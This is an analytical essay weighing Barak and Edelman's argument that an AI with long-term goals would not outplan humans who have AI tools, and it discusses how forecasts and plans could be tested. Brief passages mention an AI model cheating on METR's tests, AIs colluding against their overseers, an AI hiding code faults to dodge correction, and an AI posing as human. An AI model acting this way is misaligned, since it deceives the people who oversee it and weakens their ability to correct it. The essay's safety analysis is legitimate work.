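The chaos argument is strongest against a plan that depends on a particular outcome beyond the predictability horizon and can't be corrected along the way. Suppose the coffee firm borrows heavily to build a factory that will be profitable only if the rival collapses in the third spring and bean prices fall at the same time. If those events depend on small accidents, a smarter planner can't make the plan reliable, though it may recognize sooner that the plan is bad.

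This counts against the elaborate strategies that Barak and Edelman compare to a queen sacrifice in chess. The rules of chess determine the position after each move, so a plan can safely depend on the twentieth step. An AI that searched twenty steps ahead in a market would mostly be comparing guesses about how the market would respond.

A plan can still extend far into the future if it doesn't depend on the exact order of events. The firm might save enough cash to survive a price war whenever one starts. It might learn that the rival must repay a large loan in two years, a fixed date that doesn't depend on chaotic events. An insurer can plan for decades without knowing whose house will burn down, because it needs to predict only how many houses will. Such plans have a long horizon but little depth, and an AI might be better than people at finding them.

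The firm can also make its own future more predictable. It could sign a five-year contract that fixes the price of beans, or buy the farm that grows them, instead of forecasting the price. If an AI gained enough money or influence to do this on a large scale, it could carry out long plans even where it could never have forecast events as an onlooker.

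## Whether better foresight would beat people assisted by AI

Even if the future is predictable enough to reward planning further ahead than people can, an AI with that foresight might still fail to beat people who have AI tools of their own. In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman make this their central point against the idea that an AI pursuing its own long-term goals would escape human control. They expect most of AI's power to come from doing short tasks well, and people can use that power too.

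A goal is short-term, in their sense, if people can judge the result on its own merits. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal, even though the bridge must stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Choosing a strategy to maximise a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

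Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build a powerful AI with long-term goals. They doubt that a company or country using only AIs with short-term goals would be at a severe disadvantage. They argue that a long-term AI would need such a large advantage to take over, because it would face a future humanity equipped with short-term AIs.

They also think groups matter more than individual brains. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and could build on more of other people's work, not because he was cleverer. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, replied that AIs might combine their efforts much better than people, who exchange information slowly and don't fully trust each other.

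### Borrowing the AI's skills

If developers could extract the useful parts of a long-term AI without its goals, people would soon share its advantages. Barak and Edelman mention that AlphaZero inspired improvements to Stockfish, which later beat programs trained the way AlphaZero was. But borrowing ideas from a program is much easier than extracting a working part to use in another. A commenter objected that nobody knows how to extract such parts, even in principle, and Edelman agreed that it would probably be extremely hard.

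Barak, though, expects developers to train most systems on short-term goals from the start, so people may not need to extract anything. People would then have their own engineering and forecasting tools and lack only whatever the long-term AI had learned about strategy.

### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman contrast two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and may suggest alternatives, but people decide. It has to explain how its advice would improve something they can measure, such as market share. An AI chief executive follows a plan that the owners can't check, so they have to trust the whole strategy.

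Barak later described how the first arrangement might work in a software company. One AI proposes a new feature and names the measure it should improve, such as how fast the website loads. Other AIs write the code and look for faults in it. The company then tries the feature on some customers. Managers need to know what gain was promised and whether it appeared, but they don't have to understand the code. A commenter compared this to people with no technical knowledge settling an argument between two senior engineers, and doubted that it would work if the AIs knew far more than the managers.

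Insisting on explanations may cost the coffee firm less than it seems, because the board's caution costs money only when the AI is more reliable than the board has reason to believe. Suppose the firm's adviser offers a plan worth $8 million. An AI chief executive has a plan that nobody can check. It gains $12 million if the AI's model of the market is right and loses $10 million if the model is wrong. If q is the chance that the model is right, the second plan is better only if 12q − 10(1 − q) > 8, which means q must be above about 82 per cent. At 70 per cent, the plan is worth only $5.4 million on average, so an AI-run firm that followed it would do worse on average than the firm with the cautious board.

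The board can't remove its doubts by checking the reasoning alone. Barak and Edelman rely on the principle that checking an answer is easier than finding it, but by their own definition nobody can confidently judge a long-term strategy in advance. The board can check the arithmetic of a price war and still not know whether the rival will leave the market.

A third possibility is an AI with superhuman gut feeling that makes a lot of money but can't explain its decisions. Barak and Edelman don't rule this out, but they saw no evidence for it in the successes of AI up to 2022. They add that the gut feelings of great executives are often about which measure matters most, such as market share rather than short-term profit. An AI adviser could state such a judgement in a sentence, and a board could act on it.

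### What the Swedish test scores show

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance exams, from a study by Dal Bó and others, to support their view that extra intelligence helps less with long-term decisions.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568,000 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
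| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802,000 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679,000 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |

The heads of large firms scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if leading a company or country depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. They also think it implausible that companies that pay their executives so much would overlook cleverer people who would do better.

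The scores may not show such exceptional ability. They fit a common nine-point scale with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The highest score on that scale, 9, is only two standard deviations above average, so no occupation could have a mean score three standard deviations above average.

Scores also rise with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7, which is some evidence that ability helps. A commenter cited another study of Swedish data, *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, which found that more able executives ran larger companies and earned more, though the effect wasn't very large.

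Executives' average test score would also be modest if the job requires several qualities at once. Suppose the heads of large firms are the best one in a thousand at the job, and that skill at the job has a correlation of 0.25 with the test score. The best one in a thousand are on average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in skill, so their average test score would be 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the same as the Swedish figure. There are no diminishing returns in this example, because each extra point on the test improves skill by the same amount. Luck would hide the benefit of ability even more, because some people would get the job without being among the best at it.

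The same example gives Barak and Edelman some support. A machine that was average in every other respect would need a test score about 13 standard deviations above the mean to match these executives. But that calculation extends the human pattern far beyond any human score. Data on people can't show whether the relationship would level off at such scores or whether an AI might become able to do things that no executive can.

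It is also unclear whether the army test measures planning. Doctors may score highest because medical schools choose students by their exam results, while company boards look more at experience. Edelman conceded that the argument about executives might be the weakest in the essay. He added that even if cleverer people make better executives, advice from short-term AI might give an ordinary executive the same benefit.

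### Whether planning skill stops paying

Kosoy objected that if unpredictability made extra planning skill nearly worthless, as the essay argues, business acumen and military genius would not exist. Barak replied that talent exists but depends on the situation. Steve Jobs, for example, succeeded at Apple but not at NeXT, his other computer company. Kosoy answered that people could say the same of a mathematician who proves one brilliant theorem and fails to prove another. He added that a large enough gap in talent can still produce very lopsided results.

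She also questioned the appeal to chaos. Forecasts of a chaotic system eventually become no better than guessing its long-run average, but wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries without settling around an average.

In a reply collected on the AI safety forum page *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, Barak said that a fairly simple rule can best capture the predictable part of the future, that the rest is noise in the long run, and that complex rules tend to be more sensitive to noise. Suppose the coffee firm looks at five signs, each equally likely to be good or bad, and misreads each one 10 per cent of the time. A simple rule is to enter a market if most of the signs are good. A more complex rule is to enter if an odd number are good, so that changing any single sign reverses the decision. The firm makes the same decision it would have made with no misreadings 84 per cent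 of the time under the first rule and 66 per cent under the second.

This is a good reason to distrust intricate plans, but an AI can use simple rules too. The outcome depends mainly on whether the best simple rules are easy to find, because people with AI tools would then find them as well. Barak gave no proof that they are easy to find in business or politics.

Kosoy told him his argument seemed suspect unless he could make it more rigorous. She added that processes run on many timescales, and that the faster ones steer the slower ones. A planner can therefore start with what it wants from the slowest process and work backwards to the faster ones. The coffee firm could decide how large a factory it will need in ten years, then how much to borrow next year, and then what to charge this month.

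### How small an advantage is enough

Other critics pointed out that a competitor needs to see only slightly further ahead than its opponent to gain an advantage. Suppose frost will raise the price of coffee beans from $100 to $130 a sack. If one firm can predict the frost ten days ahead and everyone else only nine, that firm has a day to buy at $100. An army that can forecast the weather a day further ahead than its enemy might gain even more.

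These are good examples of relative advantage mattering more than accuracy. They are weaker evidence for the dominance claim, because a ten-day weather forecast is a short-term product that people can test and buy. If both firms have the same forecast, it gives neither an advantage over the other, so the long-term AI needs an advantage that the tools can't supply.

A slight advantage also matters little unless the prize is very large or there are many chances to use it. Suppose an AI wins 51 per cent of even bets of $1 each. After 10,000 independent bets, its expected profit would be $200, and it would have about a 98 per cent chance of being ahead. After ten bets, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of being ahead and a 35 per cent chance of being behind. A trading firm makes thousands of bets, but the coffee firm may fight one price war in a decade. Slight advantages therefore add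 up fastest in short, frequent decisions, where short-term tools are also most useful.

### When others react

Foresight can lose its value once others notice it. If the coffee firm buys beans shortly before three frosts in a row, traders will start to watch its orders. The fourth time, they may buy as soon as it does and push the price to $130 before it has bought much. The firm can still predict the frost, but it no longer earns much by doing so. It can hide its orders, or sometimes buy at random as a poker player bluffs, but both cost money.

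A firm can also benefit when a rival knows its strategy. If the rival is certain that the firm's AI will never retreat, the rival has a reason to leave the market early. This holds as long as the AI can't change its strategy.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models a market in which every firm lets an AI choose its strategy. Each AI has a catalogue of possible business models, which may number in the trillions. It predicts their results over a long but limited period, chooses one and learns from what happens. It never sees how the others would have performed.

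The study proves that such a market settles into a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Each AI predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and uses the strategy that is best according to its beliefs. But its beliefs about strategies it has never tried may be wrong, and nothing corrects them.

Suppose the coffee firm earns $5 million a year from selling machines, and its AI plans five years ahead. Renting the machines out would earn $8 million a year, but the AI assigns this only a 10 per cent chance, and assigns a 90 per cent chance to earning $3 million. Trying it for a year would cost an expected $1.5 million in lost profit. If renting worked, the firm would gain an extra $3 million in each of the other four years, but at a 10 per cent chance, the expected gain is only $1.2 million. The AI therefore keeps selling machines, and its forecasts of machine sales remain very accurate.

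Looking further ahead helps in this example. Over ten years, the possible gain from renting is worth $2.7 million, so the AI would try it. But if the AI put the chance of success at 2 per cent, it wouldn't try renting even when planning over ten years. In the study's model, firms can also settle into a routine however long the AI's planning period is, as long as it is finite.

People can break the routine by adding a business model that wasn't in the catalogue, which starts a new round of learning. But the study's model assumes that people can do this, so it gives no evidence that they are better than AI at thinking of new strategies. It also shows that managers may prefer to leave a profitable routine alone. Human organisations get stuck in the same way, and the study cites earlier research on managers who invested too little in improving their methods because they learned only from what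 they had already tried.

Every firm in the model uses an AI strategist, so the model can't show whether a human board with AI tools would win. It does show that accurate forecasts aren't enough to prove a strategy is good.

### What counts as the human side

Having good AI tools doesn't guarantee people a lasting role. In chess, according to Barak and Edelman, teams of people and engines consistently beat engines playing alone in the 1990s and 2000s. By 2022 there seemed to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner no longer helped. The same may not happen in business, which is less predictable than chess.

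One commenter described how people might lose that role in business. The head of Amazon could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, while an AI could take in tens of millions of times as much, including records of what every customer did. An executive who reads only summaries will miss connections that an AI could find in the full records. If she lets AI tools find those connections and choose the strategy, the tools are in effect running the company.

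Another critic asked whether neurons are better than transistors at executive work. Barak answered that he didn't claim an AI executive would be worse than a human one, only that it wouldn't dominate people the way a chess engine does. He also expects people to be trusted more than AIs, because voters and companies choose leaders partly for sharing their interests, and an AI might have to be far better than a human candidate to overcome suspicion. Kosoy pointed out that the AI could pretend to be human, or pay a person to act as its front.

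People assisted by AI also need that AI to do what they want. Kosoy argued that even short-term goals can be hard to specify. An AI told to increase the coffee firm's market share might do so with ruinous discounts. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests shows that a capable model can exploit a badly defined goal even in a fairly short task. Another commenter worried that AIs assigned to protect people might join the AIs they were supposed to stop. Barak expects a "cat and mouse" game in computer security, in which attackers and defenders both use AI and neither side necessarily gains, but that depends on the defenders' AI working for the defenders.

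If "superhuman" means better than people assisted by AI, the standard rises as their tools improve. Suppose an unaided board would earn $10 million a year, a board with this year's AI tools $14 million and an AI-run firm $15 million. The AI-run firm is $5 million ahead of the unaided board but only $1 million ahead of the assisted one. If next year's tools raise the assisted board's earnings to $16 million, the AI-run firm will no longer be superhuman by this standard, although it hasn't become any worse. In the discussion under *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, benwr answered that human strategic ability changes anyway. Crowdfunding, for instance, let people coordinate in a new way.

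A standard that changes with people's tools is reasonable for judging who would win a contest, but it is a poor measure of progress in AI. A fair comparison would state which tools the people had and when. It could also test what the people contributed by having the tools run the same business without them. A drop in profits would show that the people had been adding something, rather than just overseeing a firm that the AI ran.

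### Assumptions from 2022

Some of what Barak and Edelman assumed about training is out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning had very limited success outside games and other simple settings, but it has since contributed to large gains in programming and mathematics.

They expected developers to train AI mostly on results that can be judged quickly, and that prediction has held up better. Recent gains are largest where a program can check the answer, while a three-year business strategy still takes three years to test. Barak also predicted that an AI working alone for long periods would proceed in small steps that people could understand, as a self-driving car might cross the United States by driving from one place to the next. An AI that repairs a program one fault at a time fits that description, though small steps can still add up to a long plan.

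What counts as "short-term" can also change. A commenter warned in 2022 that if companies always trained AI on the longest tasks they could manage, those tasks might keep getting longer. Barak answered that training needs more special tricks as the horizon grows. He suggested that if the costs rise quickly and the benefits shrink, the most economical horizon might stay fairly short for a long time. METR's measurements show that the tasks AI can complete have become much longer, but they don't show that its strategic foresight has too.

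Developers might also lengthen the horizon by accident. Suppose an AI hides a fault in its code, and its developers find out six months later. If they then train it not to do this, they are training it on a result that took six months to appear. It might learn to stop hiding faults, or to hide them so well that nobody notices even after six months.

Barak wrote his replies in 2022, before the first reasoning models, so we can't tell from them whether he would make the same argument today. He and Edelman named research whose results could change the conclusion. They wanted to know how noise and unpredictability affect reinforcement learning, especially whether larger models keep their advantage over smaller ones as the environment becomes less predictable.

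## What would count as evidence

The research Barak and Edelman proposed would show how noise affects a machine's learning, but not how its foresight compares with people's. That comparison needs a different test for each of the three claims.

### Testing forecasts

The forecast claim needs a *prospective test*, in which both sides record their predictions before the outcome exists. Paleka, Goel and colleagues call this the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Prospective tests are slow, because a question about next year takes a year to answer, so researchers often run *backtests* instead. They ask a model about past events that it supposedly knows nothing about.

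Backtests can give away the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks a model a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the model can deduce that the answer is no from the fact that the researcher already has it. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published set, and at least 10 per cent in another, needed little or no forecasting for reasons like this. Search engines can also reveal answers. A search for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

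Both sides also need the same information. In the crowdfunding tournament, Csaszar and colleagues gave managers and models the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out each project's name and the money it had raised so far. They hid instructions in the summaries for language models to use special words, and excluded managers whose answers suggested they had used a model. Three investors worked from paper, on camera. The researchers put everyone's predictions in a public archive before the results were known. But the projects closed within weeks, so the tournament didn't test who predicts better over several years.

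An AI with internet access could match human forecasters by copying them, since many test questions come from websites where people publish forecasts or bet on events. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the AI the human forecast and measuring how much the AI improves on it.

A test should compare the AI with strong human forecasters, because the choice of team can change the conclusion. According to Tetlock, in *How much better can we get*, teams of superforecasters predicted events 400 days ahead as accurately as regular forecasters predicted them 150 days ahead. An AI that matched those teams would look far-sighted next to regular forecasters, but it would be no better than the best human teams.

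The test should also include a simple statistical model, such as one that assumes past rates will continue. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the 284 experts in Tetlock's earlier study made about 29,000 predictions and struggled to outperform even simple models. If such a model predicted as well as the AI, the fact that the AI outperformed people would be poor evidence of unusual foresight.

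### The Brier score

Researchers can compare the two sides with the Brier score from the earlier coup example, in which lower is better. For a single yes-or-no question, it is

(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an AI gives a 60 per cent chance that the coffee firm's rival will leave the market. If the rival leaves, the AI scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and if the rival stays, it scores 0.6² = 0.36. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

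Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that would not tempt weather forecasters to say something other than what they believed. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating her true belief. To see that the Brier score has this property, suppose she believes the probability is p but states q. Her expected score is

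p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 60 per cent and says so, she expects to score 0.24, but if she claims to be certain, she expects 0.40. Counting correct calls doesn't penalise exaggerated confidence, because a forecaster who says 51 per cent gets as much credit as one who says 99 per cent.

An average Brier score can still mislead. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events that have an even chance of happening and 50 about rare events that each have a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only guess at the others averages 0.125. Another knows only the 5 per cent base rate for the rare events but improves her score on the even-chance questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Her average is about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. A firm that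 mainly fears a rare disaster, such as an antitrust case, would probably prefer the first forecaster, so a test should report scores on rare events separately.

Luck is a bigger problem when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose the answers to 100 questions about the coffee trade all depend on whether the rival leaves, which has an even chance. An honest forecaster says 50 per cent each time and will score 0.25. Ten reckless forecasters each pick an outcome at random and treat it as certain. They score 0 if they are right and 1 if they are wrong, which is much worse on average, but one of them will almost certainly get the best score. Repeating the test over separate periods prevents one lucky guess from deciding the result.

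The test should also report results by lead time. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested language models on predicting the course of Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. On questions about quantities, such as how many cities a civilisation would have, the average error was nearly five times as large for forecasts 210 turns ahead as for forecasts 30 turns ahead. If a test averages results across all lead times, an AI could win because of its short-range forecasts alone.

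### Testing plans

Testing the plan claim requires carrying out the plans. Suppose the coffee firm operates in 200 towns. For each town, an AI and a strong human team each write a two-year plan with the same budget, which includes the cost of running the AI. A coin toss decides which plan the firm follows there. The side that wrote it stays in charge and can revise it, because the test also measures replanning.

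If managers chose the plans themselves, they might use the AI's plan mostly in growing towns. That would make the plan look better than it was, as happened with the price cuts in the earlier example. The coin toss makes growing and shrinking towns about equally likely to follow either plan.

The firm should decide in advance what counts as success, such as total profit after two years. The people who judge the results should not know who wrote each plan, especially when judging something less exact than profit, such as the firm's reputation. Local managers shouldn't know either, if possible, because they may work harder on a plan they trust. New instructions sent at three in the morning would reveal that an AI wrote them, so an intermediary could deliver both sides' instructions at the same times and in the same format.

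### The plan that nobody followed

Forecasts about plans are harder to check than weather forecasts. A weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but if a firm cuts its price, nobody will ever see what would have happened had it kept the price.

This makes it hard to reward good advice. Suppose cutting the price has a 60 per cent chance of success and keeping it has a 10 per cent chance. The board chooses whichever option its adviser rates higher, then scores the adviser's forecast for that option. An honest adviser recommends the cut and expects a Brier score of 0.24. A dishonest adviser claims that the cut has only a 5 per cent chance, so the board keeps the price and the adviser expects a score of 0.09. Lower Brier scores are better, so the dishonest adviser looks more accurate despite leading the firm to choose the option more likely to fail. The board doesn't discover the lie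 because it never tries the cut.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, describe the usual solution, which is to choose partly at random so that every option has some chance. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies this to bets on whether scientific results will hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Repeating every study would cost too much, but a simple rule could give each a 5 per cent chance of being repeated, so that forecasters have a reason to be honest about all of them.

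To get honest advice, the firm sometimes has to follow a plan that it expects to fail. If it tries the worse-looking plan only one time in 20, that plan's score has to count 20 times as much to keep the incentives right, so a single lucky or unlucky result can dominate the adviser's reward. Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring forecasters against a *proxy*, a fact that the decision-maker can check and that is related to how good the options are. The coffee firm might ask its advisers to predict the result of a private customer survey, and then always choose the best-looking plan. But the survey result may be only weakly related to what happens in the third year of a price war.

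In a simulation, researchers can see what happens both with and without a change. Lee and colleagues copy a saved game, make one change, such as adding 500 gold to a civilisation's treasury, and let the modified game continue so that they can score forecasts about it. They also propose running the same starting position many times with different random events. A single run shows only whether an outcome happened, while 100 runs would show its probability to within about 10 percentage points.

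The value of a rerun as evidence depends on how the other players behave in it. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) reruns a scene in a driving simulator with one car acting differently while the other follows a fixed script. If a price war were rerun this way, the rival would never respond. In Freeciv the opponents do respond, but by fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to human-like opponents who adapt. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another test of AI in a simulated civilisation, warns that good performance in it does not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

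Trials at many similar firms or sites avoid this problem, though they measure only the average difference between the two kinds of plan. A company that intends to use an AI planner everywhere could choose at random which sites get it first and compare them with the sites still waiting. This works only if the sites have little effect on one another. Suppose an AI-run shop earns an extra $100,000, but customers would otherwise have spent $60,000 of that at the company's shop in the next town. The two shops' results differ by $160,000, but the company has gained only $40,000.

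When a firm makes a single decision for a whole country, such as whether to start a price war, researchers have no second site to compare it with. They could compare it with decisions by similar firms in other countries, but the less similar the firms are, the more of them they would need.

### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose that in each of several closely matched pairs of towns, an AI plans one town and a human team plans the other. The AI wins a pair if its town earns more. If the two are equally good, the AI should win half the pairs. Researchers want to know how many pairs they need to detect an AI whose true win rate is 60 per cent.

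They usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (80 per cent *power*). For a true win rate of p, the number of independent pairs is about

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]².

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. With p = 0.6, the test needs about 194 pairs, and the AI would have to win about 111 of them for researchers to conclude that it was better. The last column of the table shows how long the test would take if each pair followed a five-year strategy and the pairs ran one after another.

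| True win rate | Pairs needed | Years, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,904 | 24,520 |
| 55% | 783 | 3,915 |
| 60% | 194 | 970 |
| 70% | 47 | 235 |
| 80% | 20 | 100 |

Researchers would have to run the 194 five-year strategies in parallel, because running them in sequence would take 970 years. Pairing also reduces the number of plans they need. Without it, they would need about 388 plans in each of two separate groups to detect a difference between success rates of 60 and 50 per cent.

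These numbers assume that the results are independent, but firms in the same country may all suffer from the same recession. If the pairs came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between results in the same group, the test would need 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many pairs, or about 540. Similarly, each model in the crowdfunding tournament made 870 comparisons, but those comparisons all depended on the outcomes of the same 30 projects.

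### Adding people with AI tools

To test the dominance claim, researchers need a third group, people who use AI tools for shorter tasks. The rules must stop this group from asking a chatbot for a complete strategy and following it, or the test would compare one AI strategy with another.

The AI and the assisted team should also compete directly. An AI-run coffee firm might earn more than one run by the assisted team when each has its own market, but lose customers to it when they share one. The reverse could also happen if the AI is especially good at anticipating its rival.

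This is the hardest of the three claims to test because the gap may be small. If the AI wins 60 per cent of contests against unaided people but only 52 per cent against people with tools, the number of contests needed to detect its advantage rises from 194 to about 4,900. But AI dominance would mean a win rate well above 52 per cent, and 20 independent contests would probably be enough to detect a rate of 80 per cent.

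### Isolating foresight

Researchers can rule out speed, knowledge and numbers as the reason for the AI's success by giving the human team more time, sharing all documents and limiting the AI to one running copy. They can then vary the AI's planning depth and keep everything else the same.

A test could compare versions of the AI that plan two, four and eight steps ahead, with the same world model and computing budget. The shallower versions could use their spare computation to simulate each sequence of steps more often. If the AI beats the human team 50 per cent of the time at two steps and 60 per cent at eight, looking further ahead probably explains the gain. If it wins 60 per cent of the time at every depth, its advantage comes from something else, perhaps a better estimate of how customers respond.

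In a related experiment, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*) tested Leela Chess Zero for contradictory judgements, such as different evaluations of a position and its mirror image. When the program examined eight times as many positions per move, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The experiment measures the benefit of more search, which isn't necessarily deeper, because the program can use the extra positions to consider more options as well as to look further ahead.

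Limiting search depth doesn't remove all foresight. AlphaZero's network learned from earlier searches, so even its immediate judgement of a position reflects their results. Language models are harder to test this way because they have no setting for search depth. Researchers can ask a model to consider only two steps, or they can cap the length of its output, but it may still look further ahead internally.

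### Judging plans that people can't follow

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that people can't predict exactly what a system smarter than any human will do. He reasons that a person who could accurately predict its every decision could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

The argument shows only that people can't predict everything such a system does. Anyone can predict a chess engine's move when it has only one legal move, and Yampolskiy accepts that people may do better than guessing. The main reply, which he also quotes, is that people can predict that a system will succeed without predicting its actions. The makers of Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would play, but they knew it would try to win. Writers on AI safety use the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist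 Vernor Vinge, for the idea that as a system gets smarter, an observer becomes less certain of its exact actions but more certain of their result.

But this confidence depends on already knowing that the system is good at the task. A chess engine's record of wins justifies it, but a new AI strategist has no such record. Unpredictable moves aren't enough to show skill, because people can't predict the moves of a bad planner that acts at random either. A board therefore needs some other reason to trust an opaque plan.

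A board could judge the AI by its results. Fluri and colleagues note that people can easily see whether a chess engine wins, even though they can't tell which of its moves are mistakes. This works only with many results. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI's plans fail less than one time in 20, the board would need to see 59 independent successes in a row. Those plans would also have to resemble the next one, so a good record in setting weekly prices would be weak evidence that the AI's plan for a price war would succeed.

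The board could learn more from each plan by asking the AI for intermediate predictions before the plan starts. The AI might predict, for example, that the rival will close a factory within six months. Suppose the board gives the AI's model of the market an even chance of being right, and each prediction has an 80 per cent chance of coming true if the model is right and a 40 per cent chance if it is wrong. After four independent successes, the odds in favour of the model are 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent. That is more than the 82 per cent that the opaque plan in the earlier example needed to be worth following. With three successes and one failure, the probability is only 73 per cent.

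The predictions must be hard enough that a worse model would often get them wrong. Predicting that more people will buy coffee machines before Christmas proves nothing. The results also need to arrive before the firm makes a commitment it can't reverse. Even then, a model that is right about the first year may be wrong about the third.

The AI could also explain its plan in a form that a weaker planner can check. A board might not be able to confirm that a price war will succeed, but it can notice a contradiction if the AI gives the rival a 30 per cent chance of leaving within one year and only 20 per cent within two. Fluri and colleagues used checks like this on chess programs and language models. In about 120 of 400,000 positions, the chess program Leela changed its evaluation by more than a quarter of the full scale after the move it had recommended was played. In one of these positions,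 its estimate of its winning chances fell from 68 per cent to zero. When the researchers searched deliberately for another kind of contradiction, they found up to nine times as many as by random sampling.

Contradictions show that at least one of an AI's judgements is wrong, but judgements can be consistent without being right. An AI could, for example, consistently and wrongly predict that every rival will give up after six months. Explanations can also persuade people without helping them judge a plan. To test whether explanations help, researchers could show board members a mixture of sound plans and deliberately flawed ones, and see whether they can tell them apart better with the explanations. They could also check whether a weaker planner makes better plans after studying an explanation, as the AlphaZero researchers did when they tested concepts on a weaker version of the program.

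### Findings that would count against the claims

If a test is small, failing to find an advantage is only weak evidence against one. An AI with a true win rate of 60 per cent would show a statistically significant advantage in only about one in eight tests of 20 decisions. A large test that found no advantage would be much stronger evidence.

The forecast claim would be in doubt for long-range strategy if the AI's advantage vanished as lead time grew. If neither the AI nor the human team could beat the statistical model three years ahead, the likely reason would be that the outcomes were unpredictable, so extra foresight would not help. If the human team still beat the statistical model and the AI only matched the team, the outcomes would be partly predictable, but the AI would be no better at predicting them.

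Evidence that better models make worse long-range forecasts would also count against the forecast claim. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports a pattern of this kind in simulated Freeciv games, which include sudden shocks such as wars and changes of government. Lee and colleagues cite its finding that, at the longest lead times, a civilisation's treasury ended up below the model's stated tenth percentile about half the time. With well-calibrated forecasts, that would happen one time in ten. Freeciv is only a game, but the same result in real markets would suggest that more capable models become overconfident in the long-range forecasts that strategy most depends on.

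The plan claim would suffer the most damage if an AI forecast better than people but its plans earned no more than theirs when both had equal resources. If its plans did earn more, but its advantage was just as large when it could look only two steps ahead, something other than deeper foresight would explain the advantage. The dominance claim would fail if people with AI tools matched the AI in a large test, even if the AI easily beat people without them.

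## Tests against people so far

AI systems have beaten managers and investors at ranking new products, roughly matched elite human forecasters on one set of questions, and won an open forecasting contest. These results support the forecast claim for periods of weeks and months. The few tests that compared AI plans with human ones took place in simulations, so they are much weaker evidence for the plan claim.

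### Ranking new products

The venture tournament by Csaszar and colleagues is the closest of these tests to a business decision. The task was to predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. Each of 19 language models compared all 435 possible pairs of projects in both orders. The 346 managers judged only three pairs each, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects. All the predictions were made by 2 November 2025, and the last project stopped raising money on 29 November.

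In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the forecaster put the projects in the right order, and 0 means the ranking was no better than chance. The last column shows how much money the forecaster's five favourites raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
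| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The best model clearly ranked the projects better than the managers did. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, because there were only 30 outcomes. The rough 95 per cent intervals are 0.52 to 0.87 for the model's correlation and 0.11 to 0.70 for the investor's. A direct test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

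The managers did as well as many of the models at finding the most successful projects. Two projects raised 78 per cent of the money raised by the top five, so this measure depends mostly on whether a forecaster put both in their own top five. The best investor must have missed one of them. A venture fund that earns most of its profit from a few big successes might therefore have preferred the managers' ranking to the best investor's, even though the managers' ranking was worse overall.

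Choosing the best of 19 models after the results are known also overstates AI's ability, since the top model was probably lucky as well as good. The average model scored 0.51, only slightly above the best investor, though the 19 included some small and old models. Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 later projects, without people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation fell to 0.63, and a version of GPT-5 did better, at 0.69. Many of the later projects raised almost nothing, which made them harder to rank.

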